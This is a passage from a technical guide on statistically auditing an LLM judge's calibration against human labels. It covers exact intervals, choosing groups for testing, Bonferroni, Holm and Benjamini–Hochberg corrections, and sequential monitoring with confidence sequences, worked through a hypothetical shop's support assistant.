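Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum and reports that with 11 to 20, a test designed to reject falsely 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The shop's 20 prompts are at the top of that range. Replies could also be clustered by customer session or by day, since replies from the same long session or the same day may share an error.

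### Small samples and lopsided residuals

The t-test relies on the mean residual being roughly normally distributed, which can fail in small samples, especially with pass-or-fail labels. Suppose f predicts a 97% chance of passing for every program in a group, and all 30 programs in the audit pass their tests. Every residual is +0.03, so the standard deviation is zero, t is infinite and the test rejects the null hypothesis with a p-value of zero. But even if the true pass rate is 97%, all 30 programs would pass about 40% of the time.

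An exact method avoids this. The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible number of passes, and for 30 out of 30 it runs from 88% to 100%. Subtracting the prediction of 0.97 gives an interval for the mean residual of about −0.09 to +0.03, which includes zero. The method also works when predictions vary, because the team can find the average prediction by scoring every response in the group, which requires no labels. However, the interval is wider than necessary when f predicts individual labels well, because the method doesn't use that information.

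Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual intervals for binary scores on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also did poorly in small samples. The Wilson interval, which uses a different approximation for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval did well, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. These results are for proportions of correct answers rather than residuals, but if the labels are binary, the team can use any of these intervals for the average label and subtract the average prediction, as above.

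With graded labels, rare, large residuals can make the t-test reject too often. Suppose 98% of replies have a residual of about +0.01, and the other 2%, which contain a serious blunder that the judge misses, have a residual of −0.49. The mean residual is zero. But a random sample of 80 has a 20% chance of containing no blunders, in which case the residuals cluster tightly around +0.01 and the t-test rejects. The false rejection rate is therefore at least 20% instead of 5%. Bootstrapping doesn't fix this, because it only resamples the same 80 replies.

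Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for any bounded variable and any sample size. Residuals lie between −1 and 1 when labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the 95% interval is

ε̄ ± 2√(ln(40)/(2n)).

For 80 labels that is ±0.30, compared with ±0.045 from the t-test. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 3,000 labels, which few teams can collect. An easier precaution is to plot the residuals. If a few extreme ones dominate, the team can sample more heavily from the kinds of reply where they occur and weight the results accordingly.

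### Errors in the oracle labels

Random rater errors that average out to zero don't bias the mean residual, but they make it noisier. If the standard deviation is 0.20 for residuals under perfect labels and 0.15 for rater noise, the total is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25, and the shop needs 56% more labels for the same standard error. Landesberg and Narayan's GPT-5 oracle had this kind of noise, because they ran it at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers vary from run to run, and graded each response only once.

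Random errors in pass-or-fail labels shrink the residual. If 10% of labels are flipped at random in both the fitting and the audit sample, a true pass rate of q appears as 0.1 + 0.8q. A true mean residual of −0.05 therefore appears as −0.04, which is harder to detect.

Suppose instead that the raters are consistently too strict by 0.05. If the same raters supplied the fitting labels, f was fitted to their strict grades and the error cancels in the residual. The audit may then pass while every reported average is 0.05 too low. If only the audit raters are strict, perhaps because the shop has changed agencies, the mean residual falls by 0.05 and the audit may fail, although the judge is as good as before. To tell a stricter panel from a failing judge, the shop can include some already labelled base-policy replies in the audit batch, without telling the raters which they are. If those replies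 get lower grades than last time, the grading has become stricter.

A bias that the raters share with the judge is harder to find. If both favor a friendly tone, scores and labels rise together when the new version becomes friendlier, and the residuals stay near zero. Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark could have this problem, because the judge and the oracle were both OpenAI models and used the same grading prompt. Passing the test on that benchmark is evidence that f predicts GPT-5's grades, which may differ from the grades people would give.

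## How should the groups be chosen?

A group deserves its own test if someone will make a claim about it, or if there is a specific reason to think the same score means something different there. If the shop publishes a quality figure for each version of its assistant, each version is a group. German replies may deserve a test even if nobody reports on them separately, because the judge might be worse at German, and the error in the overall figure would grow with German traffic. Landesberg and Narayan suggest auditing by policy, time window, user segment or type of task. The budget limits how many groups can be tested, since 600 labels cover three to twelve groups at 50 to 200 labels per audit.

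### Policies

A team can't audit every prompt edit. If an edit only corrects a phone number, and the length, formatting and scores of the replies stay about the same, the team can reasonably pool the new version with the old one. A version with a new model, a new tone or much longer replies needs a separate audit, because judges may react to style as well as quality.

When developers train a model against a reward model, each checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) is a new policy, and training can push it towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) identifies only a few calibrated process reward models, which score the individual steps of an answer, and all of them are calibrated for a single policy and applied after training. It is therefore unclear how well such a calibration would hold for a policy trained on the scores. Developers who train on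 these scores should audit several checkpoints, including the one they will release.

Policies from the judge's own model family are another natural group. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges don't. Many of the effects were small, but the gaps between good models are small too. The 0.02 difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the judges' bias towards their own answers. Family favoritism may remain even when no model judges itself, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for it in panels whose judges never score their own outputs.

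Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had judges score selections instead of written text, so that style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The shop should therefore hide authorship from its judge, though the judge might still favor written replies in a familiar style. Higher scores for a related model could also simply mean better answers. An audit helps distinguish bias from quality because the residual compares each prediction with the label it was meant to predict.

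### Time periods

Calendar windows suit gradual changes, such as raters slowly becoming stricter, but work badly for sudden ones. Suppose an update to the judge on 21 June makes the predictions 0.06 too high from then on. The update affects a third of June's replies, so the mean residual for the month is only −0.02. Splitting June at the update would give mean residuals of zero before it and −0.06 after. The shop should therefore start a new window whenever it knows that the judge, the grading instructions or the group of raters has changed, and use calendar windows in between.

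Updating a judge model can change its verdicts substantially. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same conference submissions by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points from the earlier Claude Opus to the later one, and by 53 points for Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

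The direction of the change is hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 on average, which could be chance, but it was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores were the same number.

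Even successive updates of one model can move its agreement with human raters in opposite directions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. The study used a hosted service that can change the model behind a name, so a team that logs only the name may miss an update.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes detecting silent updates to the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the assistant can't affect these items, so if the gap between scores and labels moves, the judge has changed. Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected the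 switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and a quarter of the rescoring, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Even the better setup typically took about 500 items to detect the switch, so it can date a change only roughly.

### Domains

Teams usually define domains by task type, language or difficulty. The shop might separate late parcels, returns and device setup. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) studied a judge that checks database queries, and found that the quality of its verdicts depended on the prompt and on the database's structure and vocabulary. With the production prompt, GPT-4o mini agreed with humans barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement), while another prompt raised this to 0.37. The study defines calibration as agreement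 with humans and treats it as a property of the judge, prompt and domain together.

Groups should also be defined by language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether researchers validated the judge in every language they used it for. More generally, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) recommends that reports on LLM judges include results for separate slices of the data.

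Results grouped by difficulty are harder to interpret, because hard questions differ from easy ones in other ways. In the MATH benchmark, for example, the difficulty levels differ in subject mix and answer length. If the reward model fails the test on hard questions, the cause may be the length of the answers rather than the difficulty.

The groups should also reflect how the labels are obtained, which is easy to overlook. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* compares eight domains whose labels come from different rules. In arithmetic, the final number must match. Code must pass unit tests, and a summary must share enough words with a reference summary. Word overlap is a crude measure of summary quality, so a nonzero mean residual there may come from errors in the labels rather than in the judge. If the shop takes its labels from refund records for returns and from human raters for everything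 else, returns should be a separate group.

Auditing only the domains where the assistant's accuracy differs most from its accuracy in the original domain could miss domains where the calibration transfers badly. The same study tested whether this difference predicts how badly a calibration transfers. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. This method also requires labels from each new domain to measure accuracy there.

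### How finely to divide

Suppose the shop has 600 audit labels, spread evenly over three versions of its assistant, four periods and five domains. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, the possible groupings give the following precision:

| Grouping | Groups | Labels in each | 95% interval for the mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3 | 200 | ±0.035 |
| Period | 4 | 150 | ±0.040 |
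| Domain | 5 | 120 | ±0.045 |
| Version × domain | 15 | 40 | ±0.08 |
| Version × period × domain | 60 | 10 | ±0.18 |

If a version's true mean residual is −0.06, a test with 200 labels detects it about 90% of the time, and a test with 10 labels detects it about 10% of the time. If f were right everywhere, the 60 small tests would also produce about three false rejections on average.

Coarse groups can hide errors in their parts, because those errors can cancel or shrink in the average. Li simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when a strong judge checked 30% of the items. Monitoring each topic separately detected it with the same amount of checking. The experiment favored separate monitoring, because the simulated drop followed the same topic boundaries as the monitor. Real errors may cut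 across the groups a team has chosen.

The first three rows of the table can share the same 600 labels, since each label belongs to one version, one period and one domain. This gives twelve fairly precise tests, but their results can suggest the wrong cause. Suppose the only error is that f overrates version B's replies about device setup by 0.20. The mean residual is then −0.04 for version B over all domains and −0.067 for device setup over all versions. The shop might conclude that f slightly overrates version B in every domain and device setup for every version. Grouping by version × domain would show one cell near −0.20 and the other fourteen near zero.

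Separate tests can also miss an error completely. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored its own answers on programming questions but disfavored its own on medical ones. In the paper's own tests, the same judge showed almost no self-preference, which the paper suggests may be because those tests mixed several domains.

Crossing two factors is therefore worthwhile when the shop has reason to expect them to interact. Policy is worth crossing with domain if the judge comes from the same family as one of the policies, and period is worth crossing with domain if the judge has been updated. For example, the Mistral update that gave nearly every research proposal the same score still separated good from bad in code review. Without such a reason, the shop would learn more from a few large groups than from 60 tiny ones.

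Spreading labels evenly across domains overcounts those with little traffic, so a test of a version's overall quality should weight each domain by its share of the traffic.

### Choosing groups before seeing the residuals

Suppose the shop looks at all 60 cells and tests only the one that looks worst. Even if f is right in every cell, the worst one will typically appear to be off by about 0.20, and there is a 95% chance that at least one cell has a p-value below 0.05. Reporting that cell as if the shop had chosen it in advance would present noise as evidence that f is wrong.

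The same thing can happen less obviously. An analyst might define long replies as those over 200 words, find no problem, and then try 250. Or the analyst might merge May with June because they look bad together. A correction for multiple tests can handle a list of groups fixed in advance, but it can't account for the cut-offs an analyst would have tried if the data had looked different. Landesberg and Narayan advise teams to emphasize comparisons specified in advance. Before the raters start, the shop should write down each group's exact definition, the number of labels it will get and any weights.

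The shop can still look at almost everything else before it chooses the groups. It can read the new replies, measure their length and plot their scores. If it notices that half of them now contain a table, it can make the replies with tables a group, as long as it does so before it sees the labels.

### Groups must not depend on the label

The shop also has to define groups by something other than the outcome. Suppose labels are pass or fail, f predicts 0.70 for every reply, and exactly 70% pass, so the mean residual is zero. If the shop splits the replies by their label, those that passed have a residual of +0.30 and those that failed have −0.70. Both tests reject, and they would for any predictions between 0 and 1. Splitting by policy, date, language, length or judge score doesn't have this problem.

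In comparisons between two answers, group membership can depend on the label if the label affects which answer comes first. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses groups such as "the first answer is longer", where the label is 1 if a human prefers the first answer. If a team always put the preferred answer first, every label would be 1 and the mean residual would be positive in every group. The order must therefore be set by a rule that uses neither the label nor the judge's score, such as the alphabetical order of the models' names.

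Customer complaints are a borderline case. The shop knows about them before the raters start, but they often result from bad replies. Among replies with the same score, those that drew complaints will probably have lower labels, even under the base policy. A nonzero mean residual in that group is real, but it doesn't show that the calibration fails to carry over to a new policy.

For their Gemma 4 result, Zhang and Yang split the proposals into thirds by human reviewers' scores, which is fine for comparing two judges' scores on the same proposals. But a residual test with the same split would give misleading results if those reviews were also the labels. To test whether f fails on weak replies, a team should group the replies by predicted quality.

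### Searching for groups

Sometimes nobody knows where to look. The shop can then search for groups, provided it uses different labels for the search and the test:

1. Split the labelled prompts at random into two halves, keeping all replies to the same prompt together.
2. On the first half, look for features that predict the residual. A decision tree can do this by repeatedly splitting the replies on features such as length, topic or score.
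3. Write down the group as a fixed rule, such as "replies over 400 words about returns".
4. Test the mean residual of that group on the second half.

The estimate from the first half is usually too large, because the search picked the group for its extreme residuals. The second half had no part in that choice, so its estimate doesn't have this bias. But splitting the labels makes the estimate less precise. With 300 labels in each half and a group that makes up 10% of replies, the test has only 30 labels and an interval of about ±0.09. It is better to collect the second set of labels after the rule is fixed. The shop can then apply the rule to all its unlabelled replies and use the whole second set of labels on replies that match.

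Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, measured what such a search costs. They studied models' confidence in their own answers instead of judges' scores, but the residual has the same form. In their simulation, the predictions were 0.05 too low for one half of the prompts and 0.05 too high for the other half, and the errors canceled at every score. One test knew the two subgroups in advance. The other first learned a pattern in the residuals from 500 separate prompts, then checked whether it recurred in the audit sample. The table shows how often each test rejected in 2,000 simulated audits:

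| Audit prompts | Subgroups known in advance | Pattern learned from 500 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 15% |
| 500 | 65% | 47% |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 89% |

A test based only on score levels rejected about 5% of the time, as often as expected by chance. The learned test did much better, but was weaker than the test with known subgroups and needed 500 extra labels. If the shop already suspects that long replies are a problem, it should test them directly.

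Dey and colleagues also searched for groups in real answers from two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. In one case, they used 572 prompts for the search, another 572 for the test and 1,435 for a final evaluation. They used 114 of the search prompts for an initial recalibration and the other 458 to grow a decision tree. The tree picked out answers longer than 1,018 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the final evaluation, this group contained 510 answers to mathematics problems. Qwen's average confidence in them was 0.92, but only 1.2% were correct, a mean residual of about −0.90.

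The cause was the researchers' 1,024-token cap on answers. All 20 of the long answers they inspected had hit the cap before reaching a final answer. A rule that flagged answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picked out almost the same group. The researchers hadn't anticipated cut-off answers. If they had, they could have tested them without a search.

Other searches found little. Across 300 combinations of data and search settings, only seven led to a correction, all involving answer length. Each reduced the prediction error on the final evaluation prompts, but none passed the study's strictest statistical check, and the researchers had already used the same answers in earlier analyses. Another 1,440 searches, on scores that had already been recalibrated, found nothing, though each had only 75 to 100 audit prompts. With 300 labels per half, the shop would be closer in sample size to those searches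 than to the one that found the cut-off answers, so it could expect to find only large errors.

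## How should the results be corrected for many groups and repeated looks?

Each group the shop tests adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose f is right in all 20 groups on its list and the tests are independent. Each test has a 95% chance of not rejecting, so the chance that none rejects is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The chance that at least one group fails by luck is therefore about 64%. This probability is called the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests it covers.

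### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With m tests and an overall error rate of α, the shop rejects a group's null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, derives the guarantee from the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, then

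P(any false rejection) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, the cut-off for each of 20 groups is 0.0025. If the tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, the family-wise error rate is 4.9%, so the correction is only slightly conservative. Landesberg and Narayan used it in their Arena benchmark, where they tested four policies at 0.0125 each.

Holm's method, from 1979, relaxes the cut-off after each rejection:

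1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, reject nothing and stop.
3. Otherwise reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off.

Holm's later, looser cut-offs still keep the probability of any false rejection at or below α. Just before the first false rejection, all m₀ true null hypotheses are still on the list, so the cut-off is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of those m₀ p-values to be at or below α/m₀, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

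Holm's method rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, without further assumptions. The gain is often small. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of how language models treat combinations of personal attributes, the two methods flagged almost the same combinations. The gain is largest when most of the null hypotheses are clearly false. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested seven candidate rules, and the largest p-value was 0.0397. Holm's method accepted that rule because its cut-off had risen to 0.05 by the last test, while Bonferroni's excluded it because its cut-off stayed at 0.007.

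Bonferroni is still useful for reporting because it extends directly to confidence intervals. If the shop gives each of 20 groups a 99.75% interval, all 20 contain their true mean residuals at least 95% of the time. With 100 labels per group and a standard deviation of 0.25, each interval widens from ±0.05 to about ±0.08.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

With many groups, the shop may tolerate a few false alarms as long as most of the alarms are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, counted as zero when there are none. The Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps it at or below α:

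1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a cut-off of kα/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cut-off.
4. Reject that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of these are above their own cut-offs.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli method follows the same steps but first divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests and 3.6 for 20. With these stricter cut-offs, its guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other.

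Suppose the shop tests six domains at 5%. The table shows each p-value and the cut-off each method compares it with.

| Domain | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device setup | 0.0004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| Returns | 0.006 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| Late parcels | 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
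| Billing | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| Accounts | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| Gift cards | 0.40 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| Domains rejected | | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Holm stops at billing without rejecting its null hypothesis, because the p-value of 0.021 is above the threshold of 0.0167. Benjamini–Hochberg rejects the null hypotheses up to and including accounts, where the p-value of 0.034 is below the threshold of 0.0417. Benjamini–Yekutieli narrowly fails to reject the one for late parcels, so its rejections cover the same two domains as Bonferroni's.

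Benjamini–Hochberg gives the longer list but a weaker guarantee. With Holm, at least 95% of a team's audits contain no false rejection. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the share of rejections that are false averages at most 5% over many audits, but one of the five rejections in this audit could easily be false. The two guarantees are the same if f is right everywhere, because every rejection is then false, and the share is one if there are any rejections and zero if there are none.

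The difference between the methods grows with the number of tests. In Hemerik's example of 279 p-values from a model of house prices, Bonferroni and Holm each rejected 36 null hypotheses and Benjamini–Hochberg rejected 58. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Benjamini–Hochberg also found more of the biases that the researchers had planted, but a much smaller share of what it flagged was real.

### When the tests are correlated

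The shop's tests are unlikely to be independent. If three versions of the assistant answer the same prompts, a prompt that causes the judge to misscore replies can produce a large residual for all three. A reply from version B about returns also counts in two tests, one for the version and one for the domain.

Sharing f also correlates the tests, but only when the shop is testing whether the relation between scores and labels has changed. In that test, chance errors in f count as noise, and an unlucky fitting sample shifts the mean residuals of several groups at once. In the earlier example, the audit labels contributed a standard error of 0.0224 and fitting contributed 0.015. If two such groups share the whole fitting error, the correlation between their mean residuals is 0.015²/(0.0224² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.31.

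Bonferroni and Holm remain valid because the union bound holds no matter how the tests' false positives overlap, but overlap makes them stricter than necessary. If 20 tests were exact copies of each other, Bonferroni would give a family-wise error rate of 0.25% instead of the intended 5%.

Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that their p-values tend to be small together. Shared prompts usually produce this form of dependence. A shared f can do the opposite, because a fitted curve that is too steep by chance gives predictions that are too high for a group with mostly high scores and too low for a group with mostly low ones. Hemerik says that Benjamini–Hochberg often controls the false discovery rate in practice anyway, especially with two-sided p-values. Landesberg and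 Narayan suggest Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli for a team that scans many policies.

A bootstrap of the largest statistic makes use of the correlation instead of guarding against the worst case. Hemerik calls it the maxT method, and with the bootstrap people often call it Romano–Wolf. For the shop it works like this:

1. Compute t for every group and take its absolute value.
2. Draw prompts with replacement, keeping every reply to each prompt, so that all groups use the same draw. If the question is whether the relation has changed, also redraw the fitting sample and refit f.
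3. In each group, subtract the original mean residual from the redrawn one and divide by the redrawn standard error. The subtraction imitates a world in which the null hypothesis is true.
4. Record the largest absolute value across the groups.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. Reject every group whose |t| is above it.
6. Remove the rejected groups and repeat the calculation for the rest, until a round rejects nothing.

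When the groups' statistics are positively correlated, the largest of 20 tends to be smaller than it would be if they were independent, so the bootstrap threshold is lower. With 20 groups and large samples, Bonferroni requires a mean residual about 3.02 standard errors from zero. If every pair of groups has a correlation of 0.8, the bootstrap threshold is about 2.65, which helps as much as collecting about 30% more labels. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.98, and the gain is negligible. The method is therefore most useful to the shop if its versions answer the same prompts in similar ways. On one dataset with 4,088 hypotheses, Hemerik rejected 74 with maxT and 53 with Holm.

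The multiplier bootstrap is a faster variant that, instead of resampling, multiplies each prompt's centred residuals by a random number from a standard normal distribution, using the same number for that prompt in every group. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) proves that this controls the family-wise error rate in large samples, however the means depend on each other, even when there are far more means than observations.

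Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and recommends Romano–Wolf only for 30 items or more. Below that he recommends Shaffer's method, which uses the logical links between pairwise comparisons. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Mean residuals in separate groups have no such links, so with fewer than 30 prompts the shop should use Holm.

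None of these corrections can repair a p-value that was wrong to begin with. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false split (a claim that one of two tied systems is better) in 18.8% of the simulations. Clustering by repository and applying Holm reduced this to 3.5%, within the 5% target, and a clustered Romano–Wolf procedure also met the target. Clustering corrects the standard error in each test and Holm corrects for the number of tests, so the shop needs both.

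### One joint test of all groups

The shop can also test the joint null directly, with a single statistic for all the groups:

Q = t₁² + t₂² + … + tₘ².

If the joint null is true, the groups are independent and the samples are reasonably large, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. For 20 groups, the test rejects at the 5% level when Q is above 31.4.

Suppose all 20 mean residuals are 1.5 standard errors from zero, some above and some below. Each p-value is about 0.13, so no group fails by itself even without a correction. But Q is 45 and the joint p-value is about 0.001, so this many moderate deviations are hard to explain by chance. Squaring also stops positive and negative residuals from canceling, as they could in a test of the overall mean.

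The joint test is weaker than separate tests when only one group is biased. Suppose one group has t = 3.2 and the squares of the other 19 average 1, as they would by chance. Then Q is about 29 and the joint p-value is 0.08, so the joint test does not reject at the 5% level. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction do reject for that group, because its p-value of 0.0014 is below the cut-off of 0.0025. A team that expects a small bias in many groups should prefer the joint test, and one that expects a large bias in a single domain should test the groups separately. Running both and reporting whichever rejects would need its own correction, such as testing each at the 2.5% level.

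If groups are correlated, Q no longer follows the chi-square distribution, and positive correlation can make false alarms more frequent. The shop can instead compare Q with the same sum calculated in each bootstrap round, which requires no extra resampling once it has run the maxT procedure.

A joint rejection indicates that f is wrong for at least one group on the list but doesn't identify which. More elaborate versions can also estimate the minimum number of failures. Hemerik applied one to his 4,088 hypotheses. It identified 54 as false and showed with 95% confidence that at least 104 were false in total. A team that learns that f is biased on average in at least four of its 20 domains has good reason to distrust f as a whole, even if it can identify only two of them.

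### What counts as one family

All of these methods need a list of tests, and the result depends on which tests are included. The test for late parcels had a p-value of 0.011. Under the Bonferroni correction, that is a rejection in a family of four tests, where the cut-off is 0.0125, but not in a family of six, where it is 0.0083. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore declares its families before any p-values are known. Otherwise a team could change the list until an unwelcome rejection disappeared.

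*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats tests as one family if a researcher could have picked out the most striking result from among them. The paper applies the Holm correction across many interventions compared with the same baseline, but leaves its primary comparison uncorrected because it was fixed in advance as a single question.

Suppose the shop uses its 600 labels to test three versions, four periods and five domains. If these twelve tests were independent, running each at the 5% level would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and sharing labels changes this only somewhat. If the shop would announce "the calibration has failed" after any one rejection, the tests form one family, and the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0042. The same cut-off applies even if the shop lists all twelve tests in advance, because any of them could still lead to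 that announcement.

The answer is different if the tests inform separate decisions. The version tests may determine which quality figures the shop publishes, the period tests when it next refits f, and the domain tests where the raters work next month. It is then reasonable to treat the tests as three families at 5% each, as long as the shop accepts that the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 15%. If the shop is deciding only whether to launch version C, and fixed that test beforehand, it needs no correction. However, splitting twelve tests into twelve families would be the same as not correcting at all.

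### Which error costs more

In most research, a false rejection is the embarrassing error because it gets published as a discovery, but in an audit it is a false alarm that takes extra labels to check. A missed failure is worse because it lets a biased average into a report or a launch decision. A strict correction makes f less likely to be wrongly rejected, but it also makes missed failures more likely, which hurts the people who rely on f.

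Suppose 20 groups have 100 labels each and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25. If f is right in every group, uncorrected tests produce one false alarm on average. Checking that alarm with 100 fresh labels increases the total number of labels by 5%. If one group has a true mean residual of −0.06, an uncorrected test detects it about two thirds of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time with a Bonferroni correction.

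When checking takes that little effort, the shop should screen at 5% without a correction, or with Benjamini–Hochberg if there are too many alarms to follow up. It should then test the flagged groups on fresh labels with the Holm correction.

Controlling the family-wise error rate from the start makes more sense when a single rejection has serious consequences. The shop might have to discard f and relabel everything, or withdraw a figure it has already given to customers. The stricter standard is also appropriate for a public claim that the judge overrates a particular vendor's model.

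### Looking every week

Repeated monitoring adds tests even when the list of groups stays the same. Suppose f remains right all year and the shop tests a fresh batch of labels every week at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 93%. Testing all the labels collected so far each week lowers this chance, because successive tests share most of their data. It still reaches about 32% after 50 looks, and would approach 100% if the monitoring never ended.

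*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the sample size is fixed in advance. An analyst who stops as soon as the interval looks decisive tends to stop when chance has pushed it far from the true value.

If the number of looks is known, Bonferroni works, with a cut-off of about 0.001 for each of 52 weeks. For monitoring without an end date, week k can have a cut-off of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These cut-offs never add up to more than 0.05, but by week 52 the cut-off is only about 0.00002. Benjamini–Hochberg is a poor fit because it needs the complete list of p-values, and the shop can't wait for December's results before deciding about March.

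A confidence sequence is a better tool. It is a series of intervals, one after each observation, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value, so the shop can look as often as it likes and stop at any time.

One way to allow repeated looks is to treat the test as a series of bets. To test whether the mean residual is zero, the shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each label arrives, it chooses a number λ between −1 and 1, and afterwards it multiplies the stake by 1 + λε, where ε is the new residual. If the shop suspects that f is too generous, it might choose λ = −0.5. A residual of −0.20 then multiplies the stake by 1.10, and one of +0.20 multiplies it by 0.90. If the mean residual is zero, the game is fair and the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of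 ever reaching 20 in a fair game. The shop can therefore check after every label and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor.

To build the confidence sequence, the shop repeats the betting for every candidate value m of the mean residual, using ε − m in place of ε and a smaller λ so that the stake stays positive. At any moment, the interval contains the values of m whose stake is below 20. Ameur and colleagues call such a stake an e-process. They average the stakes from bets of several sizes in both directions, so nobody has to guess the direction of the error in advance. Their version tracks an agent's success rate instead of the mean residual and weights each audited residual by the inverse of its selection probability.

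They simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 episodes and updated the intervals after each episode. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence. The confidence sequence exceeded 95% because it is conservative, and its final interval was wider on average than the ordinary one. A team that will look only once, at a sample size fixed in advance, should use the ordinary interval.

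To monitor several groups, the shop can divide the error rate among them, as with Bonferroni. With three versions, each stake has to reach 60 before it triggers an alarm. The shop can also change how it chooses which replies to label along the way. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops confidence sequences for comparing customer-service configurations, using judge scores that cost about $0.01 each and human audits that cost about $0.20 each. These sequences remain valid when the team decides whether to audit a reply after seeing its score, as long as the selection probabilities are known. An extension covers audit results that arrive late.

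### When the target moves

The guarantee of Ameur and colleagues assumes a stable target, meaning that the expected outcome of the next episode is the same whatever has happened so far. This assumption holds for an unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks. It fails if the tasks are clustered or drawn without replacement from a small benchmark, or if someone updates the agent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) considers stability hard to justify in deployment, where users adapt to earlier replies and the documents a model retrieves keep changing.

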